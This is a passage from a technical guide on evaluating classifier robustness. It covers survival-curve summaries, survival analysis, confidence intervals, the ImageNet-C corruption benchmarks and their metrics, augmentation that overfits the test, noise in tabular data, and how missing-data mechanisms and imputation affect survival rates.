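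Testers often want to reduce a curve to one number anyway. Take two classifiers with these survival rates:

| Severity | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 100% | 98% | 90% | 60% | 20% |
| Classifier B | 100% | 90% | 84% | 74% | 62% |

The most common summary is the area under the curve. The tester joins the points with straight lines, averages the survival rates at the two ends of each segment, and then averages the segments. Classifier A gets 77% and classifier B gets 82%, so B looks more robust. Tang and Bharati summarise their survival curves with this formula, using the number of edits as the measure of severity.

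However, if the application needs a survival rate of at least 90%, A is acceptable up to severity 2 and B only up to severity 1. B's advantage comes entirely from severities at which neither classifier is good enough to use.

McCoppin and colleagues designed a measure for this situation, called expected viable performance. It is the area under the accuracy curve up to the point where accuracy drops below an acceptable minimum. With a minimum of 90%, the survival rates above give an area of 1.93 for A and 0.95 for B. In their own tests, McCoppin and colleagues set the minimum at 70% and found that training a model against larger attacks could lower its score. The training helped mainly where accuracy was already below 70%, and it reduced accuracy somewhat against smaller attacks.

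The minimum should come from the costs of the application, as in the mail-sorting example. For testers who have no such figure, McCoppin and colleagues suggest a default based on how far accuracy exceeds chance: 75% for two categories, 25% for ten and 1.7% for a thousand. Meeting these defaults shows only that a classifier is noticeably better than guessing. With ten categories, it could still be wrong three times out of four, which is too often for almost any use.

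Another summary, ROBY, divides the range of severities with acceptable performance by the range the tester considers plausible. A scores two out of four, or 50%, and B scores 25%. If the tester decides that nothing above severity 2 is plausible, the same curves give 100% and 50%. McCoppin and colleagues therefore note that ROBY scores are comparable only if everyone uses the same maximum severity.

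A plain area also treats every severity as equally likely. McCoppin and colleagues start from a more general formula, in which the tester weights performance at each severity by its probability. Suppose 60% of the perturbed photographs that a camera takes are at severity 1, 25% at severity 2, 10% at severity 3 and 5% at severity 4. The expected survival rate is then 88.3% for A and 85.5% for B, so A comes out ahead even without a minimum. If nobody knows the probabilities, the whole curve is more useful than any of these summaries. (Standard corruption benchmarks have summary scores of their own, such as mean corruption error and flip rate.)

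### Survival analysis

Medical researchers and engineers have long used survival analysis to study how long patients live or machine parts last. It uses two related functions to describe T, the time until a failure. The survival function, S(t) = P(T ≥ t), is the probability of lasting at least until time t. The hazard, h(t), is the rate of failure at time t among those that have lasted that long.

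Suppose someone attacks the 900 photographs that a classifier got right. In the first second, 90 of them fail, which leaves 810. In the next second, another 81 fail, which leaves 729. Fewer photographs failed in the second interval, but the hazard was the same, because 10% of the photographs remaining at the start of each interval failed.

If the attacker stops there, nobody knows how long the other 729 would have lasted. Statisticians call these cases censored. Counting only the photographs that failed would make the average survival time look far too short, and assuming that the rest failed when the attack stopped would also make it too short. Survival analysis instead uses the fact that each censored photograph lasted at least two seconds.

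Severity can take the place of time if T is the smallest perturbation that makes the system fail. This works well for worst-case tests, because an attacker allowed to make large changes can also make small ones, so an input that fails at one limit also fails at every higher limit. It works less well for random noise, because a classifier may get a photograph wrong at one noise level and right at the next, so no single level separates success from failure.

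Meyers, Saleh Sedghpour and colleagues (2024) applied survival analysis to attacks on image classifiers, with the attacker's computing time as T, in *A Training Rate and Survival Heuristic for Inference and Robustness Evaluation (TRASHFIRE)*. They tested ResNet networks with 18 to 152 layers on three image datasets, using six kinds of attack and four simple defences. They fitted models to predict how features such as the number of layers affect survival time. In an accelerated failure time model, each feature multiplies survival time by some factor. If a feature doubles survival time, as many inputs survive ten seconds of attack as would otherwise survive five.

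They used the results to calculate a Training Rate and Survival Heuristic, or TRASH score:

TRASH score = training time per example ÷ expected survival time per attacked example

Suppose training takes 500 seconds on 50,000 images, or 0.01 seconds per image, and an attack takes 0.002 seconds on average to make the classifier fail. The score is 0.01 / 0.002 = 5. Meyers and colleagues consider any model with a score above 1 broken, because attacking it takes less time per image than training it. The idea comes from cryptography, where a code is broken if someone can crack it in a fairly short time.

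All the networks did very badly against two standard attacks that follow the model's gradient. Networks with more layers survived longer, but Meyers and colleagues attribute this mostly to slower prediction. An attack runs the network repeatedly, so a slow network takes longer to attack even if just as many inputs fail in the end. This seriously limits computing time as a measure of robustness, because a developer could increase a model's survival time by adding a delay, and an attacker could cancel the gain with a faster computer.

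The score has other limitations. Meyers and colleagues calculate expected survival time as the area under the survival function up to the latest time they observed. If many inputs are still surviving then, the true average is longer and the score is too high. They also acknowledge that their attacks were not the fastest possible. A better attacker would need less time, which would raise the score. They left out training on attacked images because it takes so long, although McCoppin and colleagues found that a network trained this way lost accuracy much more gradually. The score is most useful for rejecting weak models before anyone pays for more expensive tests.

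Other researchers have used different units of time. For example, *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) counts the turns of a conversation before a language model contradicts itself.

### How precise is the figure?

A test uses a sample of inputs, and another sample would give a slightly different survival rate. A confidence interval shows how large this sampling error is likely to be. For a proportion, the Wilson interval is a good choice:

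(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed survival rate, n is the number of inputs counted, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For the blurred photographs n is 900, because the survival rate excludes the other 100. With 810 survivors, the interval runs from 87.9% to 91.8%. If the model had got only 100 photographs right when clean, and 90 of those had survived, the rate would still be 90%, but the interval would run from 82.6% to 94.5%.

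A system with a perfect score on 300 independent trials could still fail about 1% of the time, because a system with that failure rate has roughly a 5% chance of getting through all 300 without a failure. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3 divided by the number of trials. Showing that a system fails less than once in 1,000 trials therefore takes about 3,000 trials with no failures.

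This makes very low failure rates hard to demonstrate by testing. Rabanser and colleagues cite an American aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the same rule, a test would need about three billion hours without such an error.

A confidence interval accounts only for sampling error. If the 810 photographs had survived an attack instead of a blur, the 90% survival rate would still be only an upper limit on worst-case survival, however many photographs the tester used.

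### Repeated perturbations of one input

The calculations above require independent trials, and 300 blurred copies of one photograph are not independent. If the photograph shows a dog in good light against a plain wall, the classifier may get every copy right. The tester then knows that this photograph is easy but still knows very little about how the classifier will do on other photographs.

Scher and Trügler (2022), in *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, generate many random versions of a single input to estimate how likely a realistic disturbance is to change that one prediction. A doctor might want to know this about one patient's result. Levene and Harris repeatedly add random noise to a whole test set and calculate a limit that the model's error should stay below 95% of the time. Because the test set stays the same, this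 limit accounts for variation in the noise but not for how much the error would vary with new inputs.

Most tests fall between these cases, with several perturbed copies of many inputs. Suppose a tester makes ten noisy copies of each of the 900 photographs. That gives 9,000 results, but they are worth fewer than 9,000 independent ones, because copies of the same photograph tend to survive or fail together. If m is the number of copies and ρ is the correlation between results for copies of the same photograph, then:

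effective number of trials = total number of trials ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0, the 9,000 results are worth 9,000 independent trials. If ρ is 0.5, they are worth about 1,640, and if ρ is 1, only 900, because the copies add no information. At a survival rate of 90% and a ρ of 0.5, the margin of error is about 1.5 percentage points, but a tester who assumed independence would report 0.6.

Pan and colleagues found a similar problem in records of self-driving cars on public roads in California. They looked at disengagements, in which a car leaves autonomous mode, and asked whether the number per mile fell between late 2017 and late 2019. Waymo's rate seemed to fall slightly when they treated disengagements as independent events. But the monthly counts varied about twice as much as independence would predict. When they allowed for this, the standard error rose from 0.011 to 0.016, and they could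 no longer distinguish the trend from no change.

The simplest remedy is to calculate a survival rate for each input, then treat each input as one observation. Rabanser and colleagues measure an agent's consistency in a similar way. They run each task several times, calculate each task's success rate and then average over the tasks. A tester who can do 9,000 runs will usually get a more precise survival rate by using new photographs than by using more copies of the same ones.

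## What do noise and corruption tests show?

Noise and corruption tests measure average-case performance on degraded images or records. They are much less informative about conditions they leave out. Developers can also raise the score by training on distortions similar to those in the test.

### How testers generate noise

Treat each pixel as a number x between 0 (black) and 1 (white). For Gaussian noise, a program draws a random number ε for each pixel from a bell curve centred on zero and adds it:

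x′ = x + ε, where ε has standard deviation σ

The program sets results below 0 to 0 and results above 1 to 1. With σ = 0.1, about two-thirds of mid-grey pixels end up between 0.4 and 0.6. Cameras produce this kind of noise in poor light.

Shot noise comes from light itself, which reaches a sensor as separate photons. Suppose a white pixel collects λ photons on average. The program draws a photon count from a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of independent random events, and converts it back to brightness:

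x′ = Poisson(λx) ÷ λ

The standard deviation of x′ is √(x/λ). With λ = 100, that is 0.1 for a white pixel and 0.05 for a pixel at a quarter of full brightness. The darker pixel has less noise, but the noise is a larger share of its brightness (20% against 10%). A lower λ means fewer photons and more noise, so the corruption is more severe.

Impulse noise replaces a share q of the values with 0 or 1, much as bit errors do when a file is damaged. In a mid-grey picture, replacing 4% of the pixels gives the same average squared change as Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1. But Gaussian noise makes the whole picture slightly grainy, while impulse noise scatters black and white dots over an otherwise intact picture. Two kinds of noise with the same average squared change can differ in how hard they are for a model.

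### The 75 conditions of ImageNet-C

Structured corruptions imitate a particular cause of damage. Hendrycks and Dietterich used twelve of them and the three kinds of noise to make ImageNet-C from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They also released versions for smaller pictures, including CIFAR-10-C, and other researchers later adapted some of the corruptions for handwritten digits in MNIST-C.

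| Category | Corruptions | Typical causes |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | Poor light, photon counts, bit errors |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Bad focus, a textured window, a moving camera |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Precipitation, ice on the lens, strong daylight |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation, JPEG compression | Lighting, distortion, enlargement, small files |

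Each of the 15 corruptions has five severity levels, which makes 75 conditions. Where possible, the program also varies the corruption within a level, so the fog, for example, differs from one photograph to the next. Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted a fixed set of conditions to stop researchers from picking the distortions that suited their own models. They also asked researchers not to train on these corruptions.

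The five severity levels are harder for some corruptions than for others. AlexNet, the 2012 network that the benchmark uses as its reference, had an error rate of 43.5% on clean photographs. Averaged over the five levels, its error rate rose by 13 percentage points to 56.5% with altered brightness, and by nearly 49 points to 92.3% with impulse noise.

Testers have to calibrate the severity levels, because damage that every model survives, or that none can, doesn't show which models are more robust. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer image models, used ImageNet-C with CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. Gaussian noise visibly lowered CLIP's accuracy from level 3, and shot noise did so from level 4. The benchmark leaves out level 5 because the damage often hides the object. Any average over all five levels therefore includes some pictures that are nearly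 impossible to classify.

### Corruption error

Hendrycks and Dietterich summarise the 75 results in a score that allows for the difference in difficulty. Let E(s, c) be a model's error rate on corruption c at severity s. The corruption error (CE) compares the model's errors with AlexNet's:

CE for corruption c = sum of the model's E(s, c) over the five severities ÷ sum of AlexNet's E(s, c) over the five severities

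The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average CE over the 15 corruptions, written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower scores are better.

A model can get a low mCE simply by being more accurate on all photographs, clean ones included. The relative version therefore subtracts each model's clean error rate first:

relative CE for corruption c = sum of the model's [E(s, c) − clean error] ÷ sum of AlexNet's [E(s, c) − clean error]

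For example, ResNet-50 had a CE of 80 for Gaussian noise. AlexNet's average error rate on that noise was 88.6%, so ResNet-50's was about 70.9%. Compared with clean images, the error rate rose by 47.0 percentage points for ResNet-50 (70.9 − 23.9) and 45.1 for AlexNet (88.6 − 43.5), so the relative CE is 104. The relative mCE is the average relative CE over all 15 corruptions.

| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
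|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| VGG-11 | 31.0% | 93.5 | 123.3 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 84.7 | 103.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2 | 80.1 |

In tests published in 2019, mean corruption error (mCE) fell by almost a quarter from AlexNet to ResNet-50, but relative mCE rose slightly. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that the newer networks did better on corrupted pictures mostly because they were more accurate in general, and that robustness had barely changed. Some designs did improve on both scores. DenseNet-121 made more mistakes than ResNet-50 on clean photographs but fewer on corrupted ones.

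The conclusion about ResNet-50 depends on measuring the drop in percentage points, and AlexNet started with lower accuracy. Averaged over the 15 corruptions, AlexNet's accuracy fell from 56.5% to 21.1%, and ResNet-50's fell from 76.1% to about 39%, a figure calculated from its CE values. AlexNet kept 37% of its accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 51%, so ResNet-50 was clearly more robust by the ratio of robust to clean accuracy.

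The ratio can overstate the survival rate. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) measured this error on 36 vision models and 19 ways of altering images. It averaged 3.1 percentage points, which is too small to account for the 14-point gap between ResNet-50 and AlexNet. Relative mCE is a reasonable measure of how many extra mistakes a corruption causes, but a poor substitute for a survival rate when the models differ widely in clean accuracy.

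### Flip probability

A companion benchmark, ImageNet-P, tests whether a model's answer stays steady while a picture changes gradually. For each photograph, a program makes a sequence of more than 30 frames. In one kind of sequence the photograph slides sideways by a pixel per frame, and in others it tilts, rotates, brightens or collects snow. There are ten kinds in all. The flip probability is the chance that the model's answer changes from one frame to the next:

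flip probability = number of changed answers ÷ number of comparisons

In noise sequences, each frame is a separate noisy copy of the clean photograph, so the tester compares every frame with that photograph instead of with the previous frame.

When photographs gradually changed scale, ResNet-18 changed its answer between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time. This percentage is its flip probability for scale changes. Dividing a model's flip probability by AlexNet's gives its flip rate, and the average over the ten kinds of change is the mean flip rate, where lower means steadier. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and ResNet-50 scored 58.0. VGG-19 had a lower mean flip rate than ResNet-18 (66.9 against 72.8) but a higher mean corruption error (88.9 against 84.7), so a model that is steadier under tiny changes isn't always more accurate under heavy ones.

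Like prediction stability, flip probability doesn't depend on the correct label. It can also be low despite a lasting failure. Suppose a model labels the first four of 31 frames of a dog "dog" and the other 27 "bear". Comparing each frame with the one before it gives one change in 30 comparisons, a flip probability of 3.3%. Comparing each later frame with the first, as in the noise sequences, would give 90%.

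### Training for the test

Scores on ImageNet-C improved quickly after 2019. A copy of the benchmark's leaderboard on Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, lists a version of ResNet-50 with an mCE of 53.6. Its clean error is 24.2%, about the same as the original ResNet-50's, so the gain didn't come from better general accuracy. The developers had added altered copies of the training pictures, a method called data augmentation.

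A network trained on pictures augmented with motion blur will do well on a test of motion blur, so researchers usually exclude the test's corruptions from training. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, showed that this precaution is not enough. They trained networks on several simple alterations, none of which was motion blur, and tested them on motion-blurred pictures. Colour changes in training didn't help, but shifting, shearing and rotating did, apparently because the training program overlaid several shifted copies of a picture, which looks like blur.

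Mintun and colleagues treated two alterations as similar if they changed a trained network's internal description of pictures in similar ways. They then took nine basic alterations, made every possible combination (2⁹ = 512) and trained a network with each. For every corruption in CIFAR-10-C, they measured its distance from the closest of many sampled training alterations. A shorter distance generally went with fewer errors, with a rank correlation above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions. The similar pictures could also be rare, since a network trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur handled impulse noise well until almost none of the training pictures contained it.

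If resemblance explains the gains, they should shrink on unfamiliar corruptions. Mintun and colleagues built 30 new ones, including sparkles, checkerboards and ripples, and kept the ten that differed most from ImageNet-C. They chose severities so that a network with ordinary training made about as many errors as on the original benchmark. All the networks in this table are ResNet-50s, and the figures are plain error rates, not mCE:

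| Training method | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on new corruptions | Gain over ordinary training, old | Gain, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 52.4% | 55.8% | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| ANT | 48.8% | 53.9% | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 | 9.4 |

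Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of the training images, and AugMix, which mixes a wider range of alterations, tied on ImageNet-C. On the new corruptions, Patch Gaussian kept one-eighth of its gain and AugMix kept about 60%.

Mintun and colleagues also tested five models that don't rely mainly on augmentation, to check whether the new corruptions were just harder for good models. Three did better on the new set and two did slightly worse, by 0.1 and 1.1 percentage points. Resemblance is therefore the more likely explanation for most of the methods, though less so for Stylized-ImageNet, which repaints pictures in artistic styles and doesn't look like any corruption in the test.

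The size of the remaining gain depends heavily on which new corruptions the test includes. If two of the ten had been left out, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have had error rates of 57.3% and 57.2%, compared with 57.4% for ordinary training. DeepAugment with AugMix reduced the error rate by 31 percentage points on one kind of regular noise, but by just over two on inverse sparkles.

*A simple way to make neural networks robust* presents ANT, which trains a network against noise patterns that a second network learns to produce, and argues that its result did not come from overfitting. The later test partly supports this, because ANT still beat ordinary training on unfamiliar corruptions, but by less than half as much. The comparison is approximate because ANT's network also had somewhat different training settings. Mintun and colleagues are fairly optimistic about broad augmentation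 because they think a varied set of alterations is more likely to resemble whatever corruption comes next.

They recommend reserving some corruptions for a final test, as developers already do with photographs. ImageNet-C comes with four extra corruptions for checking a model during development: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation. *BIRD* (2025), a method for transferring robustness between models, made its teacher models robust to the main corruptions and tested the student models on these four. Mintun and colleagues consider the four too similar to the other 15 for this purpose. If a teacher was trained on four other kinds of blur, a student that performs well on Gaussian blur has shown only a narrow form of generalisation.

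### Models trained on web pictures

Many current vision models see distorted pictures in training even if developers don't add them, because they learn from hundreds of millions or billions of web pictures, some of which are already noisy, blurred, foggy or heavily compressed. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) easily found pictures resembling the ImageNet-C corruptions in LAION, a large public collection of web pictures. A good score on ImageNet-C may therefore mean that a model can handle unfamiliar corruptions, or only that it has seen these before. The same doubt applies to an older result in *The Many Faces* (Hendrycks, 2021), where training first on a larger image collection lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 65.8.

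Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models on ImageNet-C, reduced to 16 categories, and found that performance had levelled off. They then designed six distortions that should be rare even on the web. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of other pictures, and another breaks it into bent vertical lines. The others add digital glitches, geometric shapes, stickers or a checkerboard of light and dark squares. Each distortion has five levels, set so that performance falls from nearly perfect at the lowest level to chance at the highest, where either people or a standard vision model fails.

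The new benchmark separated the models much better. Among nine models trained on LAION pictures, the standard deviation of accuracy was about 27 percentage points, compared with about 10 on other common benchmarks of unfamiliar images. Li and colleagues also had 19 people make 11,400 classifications of distorted pictures under laboratory conditions. The best models matched or beat the best of these people, whereas a few years earlier people usually did better than models.

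It is harder to prove that the new distortions are unfamiliar. Part of the evidence is that models perform poorly on them, but a distortion can also hurt performance by destroying more information. Comparing image features is a better check, and by that measure the new images were further from LAION than ImageNet-C was (about 70 against 40 on a standard distance score). Cameras don't produce mosaics of other photographs, however, so a high score on these images is evidence of general flexibility and only indirect evidence of how well a model handles fog.

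Zimmerli and colleagues found large differences among recent models as well. Their attack success rate is the share of pictures that a model classified correctly at first but got wrong after an alteration, although several of the alterations, including the ImageNet-C corruptions, are not adversarial. DINOv2-G, a large model trained on unlabelled pictures, did best, with an average failure rate of 10.3% (89.7% survival) across six categories that also included geometric masks, added objects and artistic renderings.

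More training data helped only a little. Across the 36 models, a tenfold increase in training images was associated with a failure rate about 3 percentage points lower, compared with about 13 points lower for a tenfold increase in model size. Larger models also tended to have more training data, so these figures don't fully separate the two effects. Two SigLIP models had about 155 times as much training data as DINOv2-G but did slightly worse. Zimmerli and colleagues suggest that the careful selection of DINOv2's training images mattered more than their number.

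People still had an advantage on one of these alterations, geometric masks. Six participants with no time limit got more than 93% of pictures right at every mask strength, while most of the models in that comparison often did much worse even with the mildest mask. Li and colleagues showed each picture for 2.5 seconds and used other distortions, so the two results are compatible. Whether machines do better than people depends on the distortion and on how long people can look at the picture.

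### Noise in tables

Noise is harder to define for a table than for a photograph, because the columns have different units and some don't contain quantities. Levene and Harris set the noise in each column in proportion to that column's standard deviation. If blood pressure has a standard deviation of 20, a setting of σ = 0.1 adds noise with a standard deviation of 2. They round the result in whole-number columns and leave categories such as gender unchanged, since changing one would make the record describe a different person.

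Their measure treats the model as a black box, so a tester needs only its inputs and outputs. It is the 95% limit on error mentioned earlier, the smallest θ for which:

P(error under noise ≤ θ) ≥ 0.95

For classifiers, "error" here is a Brier score, the squared gap between the predicted probabilities and the truth, scaled from 0 (perfect) to 1 (completely wrong). This score rises when a model keeps the same correct answer but becomes less sure of it, so θ measures growth in error and is not a survival rate.

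Levene and Harris plot θ divided by the error without noise, for values of σ from 0 to 1. A value of 2 on this robustness curve means the error has doubled. With noise in every numeric column, the error doubled at σ = 0.15 for handwritten digits and at σ = 0.30 for breast cancer diagnosis. For heart disease it never doubled, and the curve had reached only 1.94 at σ = 1. The heart disease curve is flatter partly because that model's error without noise was already 0.106, about five times the breast cancer model's 0.020. A weak classifier can have a high survival rate for the same reason.

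They also fit each curve with a Gompertz function, an S-shaped curve common in studies of growth:

f(σ) = d + (a − d) × exp(−exp(−b(σ − c)))

The lower and upper limits are d and a, b sets the steepness, and c is the point of fastest growth. To rank the five data sets, Levene and Harris drop a and d and compare only b and c. This rescales every curve to run between 0 and 1, whether the error grew twofold or two-hundredfold. On the data set ranked most robust, cancer deaths, the error doubled at σ = 0.055. The only input there is the calendar year, so this is noise of about half a year. Heart disease, whose error never doubled, came fourth. The curves are informative, but the ranking leaves out how much worse the predictions get, which most users would want to know.

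Singh, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *ASD-Bench*, did add noise to categories. They tested 17 models on a ten-question screening questionnaire for autism, in which each answer is 0 or 1. Their noise had a σ of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, cut off at 0 and 1, so a "yes" might reach the model as 0.87. They describe this as an adversarial test, but the noise is random. Their summary is that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, degraded by about 24%. That figure is a loss of 24.3 percentage points in accuracy, averaged over the noise levels, and it applies only to adults:

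| Model | Adults | Children | Adolescents |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer, tuned | 24.3 | 33.2 | 11.6 |
| FT-Transformer, tuned | 24.3 | 31.4 | 23.2 |
| XGBoost, tuned | 24.3 | 34.4 | 15.2 |
| TabPFN v2 | 26.4 | 38.2 | 34.1 |
| Random forest, tuned | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| TabNet, default settings | −1.0 | −0.2 | 0.3 |

Both tuned transformers had classified every adult in the test set correctly without noise, so their survival rate was 75.7%. The test set came from a single random split of the data and had only about 148 adults, so the 95% interval is roughly 68% to 82%.

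The loss was not specific to transformers. XGBoost, which is built from decision trees, lost just as much among adults, while TabNet, which Singh and colleagues group with the transformers, lost nothing. They argue that trees respond to inputs in steps while deep networks amplify small changes, but this doesn't explain XGBoost's loss. One possible cause is the cutoff a tree uses to separate "no" from "yes". A cutoff of 0.5 treats 0.87 as a "yes", but a cutoff just below 1 treats it as a "no". In that case, the test would be measuring how models handle values that no questionnaire can contain.

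Singh and colleagues also tested a more realistic threat, wrong answers on a form, by flipping 10%, 20% or 30% of the answers at random. However, the labels in their data come from the questionnaire, where a score of 6 or more out of 10 suggests elevated autistic traits. Flipping one "yes" can lower a person's score from 6 to 5, which may change the correct label. A model that follows the new answers would then count as having failed.

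## What happens when part of the input is missing?

People skip questions on questionnaires, laboratories lose samples and sensors stop sending data. Most models need a value in every field, so developers have to decide how to fill the gaps. The result of a missing-data test therefore depends on the model, which values are missing and what replaces them.

### Three ways for values to go missing

Statisticians distinguish three mechanisms, according to what affects the chance that a value is missing. Hospital records contain examples of all three:

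- Missing completely at random (MCAR): the chance has nothing to do with the patient. In an example from *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules*, a laboratory result is missing because someone dropped the test tube.
- Missing at random (MAR): the chance depends only on information that the record does contain. For example, doctors measure blood pressure less often in young patients, but among patients of the same age the gaps have no connection with blood pressure itself.
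- Missing not at random (MNAR): the chance depends on the missing value, or on something else that nobody recorded, even among patients whose records are otherwise alike. Bhaskaran and Smeeth (2014), in *What is the difference between missing completely at random and missing at random?*, use body mass index as their example. A doctor who can see that a patient is overweight is more likely to measure and record it.

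*Incompleteness of Electronic Health Records* gives the same definitions as formulas. M is the pattern of gaps, X the values that are present and Y the values that are missing:

- MCAR: P(M | X, Y) = P(M)
- MAR: P(M | X, Y) = P(M | X)
- MNAR: P(M | X, Y) ≠ P(M | X)

The scheme goes back to the statistician Donald Rubin. Rubin (1973), in *Missing at Random*, noted that most articles assumed this condition and ignored whatever had caused the gaps. Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, worked out when an analyst can safely ignore the cause. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?*, point out that the 1976 paper doesn't mention MCAR. It has a second condition, "observed at random", which together with MAR amounts to MCAR.

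Seaman and colleagues also found that later authors use MAR in two senses. Rubin's condition covers only the gaps that actually occurred, while most later definitions cover every pattern of gaps that could have occurred. A program that deletes values for a test can meet this second, stricter definition because its deletion rule sets the probability of every pattern in advance.

Bhaskaran and Smeeth simulated blood pressure readings that are MAR:

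| Patients | Average blood pressure | Share of readings missing |
|---|---|---|
| Young, no heart disease | 110 | 80% |
| Young, heart disease | 125 | 40% |
| Elderly, no heart disease | 120 | 20% |
| Elderly, heart disease | 135 | 10% |

If the four groups are equally large, the recorded readings average about 126 and the missing ones 117. Within each group the two averages are the same, so age and heart disease explain the whole difference.

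Nobody can confirm that gaps in real records are MAR rather than MNAR, because that would require comparing the recorded values with the missing ones. A tester who starts from complete records can delete values by any rule and still know what they were, but it is hard to choose a rule that resembles real gaps. *Prediction Pipeline Selection for Incomplete Clinical Data* cites a review of 46 studies on filling gaps in health records, in which MCAR was the most common choice, at 63%. Yet *Evaluating the Cyclical Hybrid Imputation Technique (CHIT) under MCAR, MAR, and MNAR* cites an estimate that fewer than 5% of clinical data sets strictly satisfy MCAR.

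Other kinds of data have patterned gaps too. In *Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) examined over 1,100 incomplete columns in public census tables. In 91% of them, a model could use the other columns to predict which values were missing with an F1 score above 0.9. F1 combines the share of predicted gaps that are real with the share of real gaps that the model finds, and a perfect score is 1. The pattern may be weaker than it looks, because F1 can be high simply because a column is mostly empty. If 90% of values are missing, predicting that every value is missing scores 0.95.

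Which values go missing can change the survival rate even when the number of missing values stays the same. Suppose a model correctly sorts 1,000 patients into 200 with high blood pressure and 800 without. A tester deletes 100 readings and replaces each with a normal one, so the model misses every patient whose high reading was deleted. If the tester picks the 100 at random, about 20 of them will be high readings, so about 20 answers change and the survival rate is about 98%. If the tester deletes only high readings, all 100 answers change and the survival rate is 90%.

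### Removing values from a record

A typical test has five steps:

1. Take complete records that the model classifies correctly.
2. Choose the fields that can go missing and the rule for deleting them.
3. Delete values at a set rate.
4. Fill each gap with a substitute value, or pass the model a marker that means "missing".
5. Run the model and count how many answers are still right.

The rate in step 3 is easy to misread. Suppose each record has ten fields and the tester deletes each field independently with probability 0.1. The chance that a record keeps all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or 34.9%. A test with "10% missing" therefore alters about two-thirds of the records, and 26% of all records lose two or more fields. To alter only 10% of the records, the tester would have to delete about 1% of the values.

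The intact records also raise the survival rate. If the overall rate is 90% and every intact record keeps its right answer, the rate among the altered records is (0.900 − 0.349) ÷ 0.651, or 84.6%, which is the more useful figure for a patient with an incomplete record.

The same masking probability also alters a larger share of records in wider tables. Mikriukov and colleagues mask each entry with a fixed probability. At 0.1, this would alter 52% of the records in their rice data, which has seven columns, and 81% in their dried-bean data, which has 16. Zhu and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring the share of rows with at least one error.

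A drawback of Step 1 is that complete records may not be typical. In Bhaskaran and Smeeth's simulation, young patients without heart disease would make up 25% of all patients (again with equal groups) but only 8% of those with a recorded blood pressure. A test that starts from complete records would include few of the people whose readings are most often missing. Austin, White and colleagues (2021) warn in *Missing Data in Clinical Research* that leaving out incomplete records can bias statistical estimates for a similar reason.

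### The model and the filling-in method

Imputation fills a gap with an estimated value, most simply the column's average. In the blood pressure simulation, that would give every patient without a reading a value of about 126, although the young patients without heart disease average 110. If a model then overestimates a young patient's risk, the error may come from the imputed value rather than the model. The same model might have estimated the risk correctly if the developers had used the average for patients of the same age and health. The survival rate therefore measures the model and the imputation method together.

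Small differences between methods can matter. Zhu and colleagues found that filling gaps with the median, the middle value, always worked worse than filling them with the mean, even though the median is less sensitive to extreme values. They point to columns that contain only 0 and 1 as the reason. Suppose 55 people answered "yes" (1) and 45 answered "no" (0), and 15 of the "yes" answers go missing. The median changes from 1 to 0, so all 15 gaps are filled with "no", while the mean falls only from 0.55 to 0.47.

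The source of the substitute value also matters. Mikriukov and colleagues calculate the median from the perturbed data, so the value that fills a gap in one record depends on the other records in the test. A clinic that sees one patient at a time would have to use a value from earlier data, so a test whose result is meant to apply to that clinic should do the same.

Marking a value as missing avoids inventing one, but the marker can itself carry information. If doctors order a test only when they suspect a disease, a blank result is a sign of health, and a model can learn this during training. A tester who deletes results at random gives some sick patients a blank that the model associates with being well. The model might therefore do worse in the robustness test than in the hospital, where a blank still means that doctors didn't suspect the disease.

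A tester can find out how much of a loss comes from imputation by running the same incomplete records through one model with several imputation methods, then through several models with one method. Any report of a survival rate for missing data should at least name the imputation method.

### When the remaining fields can't settle the answer

Sometimes no model or imputation method could recover the correct result. Suppose a tester deletes one answer from each completed copy of the ten-question autism questionnaire, where six or more "yes" answers suggest elevated traits. If six or more of the remaining nine answers are "yes", or four or fewer are, the deleted answer can't change the result. If exactly five are "yes", the result depends on the deleted answer.

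Suppose 200 people are in that position, and the missing answer was "yes" for 120 of them. The best a model can do is to assume "yes" every time, which gives the right result for 120 of the 200 and for 920 of the 1,000 overall. In general:

highest possible accuracy = average, over the incomplete records, of the probability of the most likely answer given what remains

If a model got every complete questionnaire right, its survival rate also can't exceed 92%, so a survival rate of 90% would be close to the best possible. This limit doesn't apply to a weak model that never changes its answer. The limit also depends on why answers are missing. If people skipped a question only when their true answer was "yes", a model that received a missing marker could infer the answer and get everyone right.

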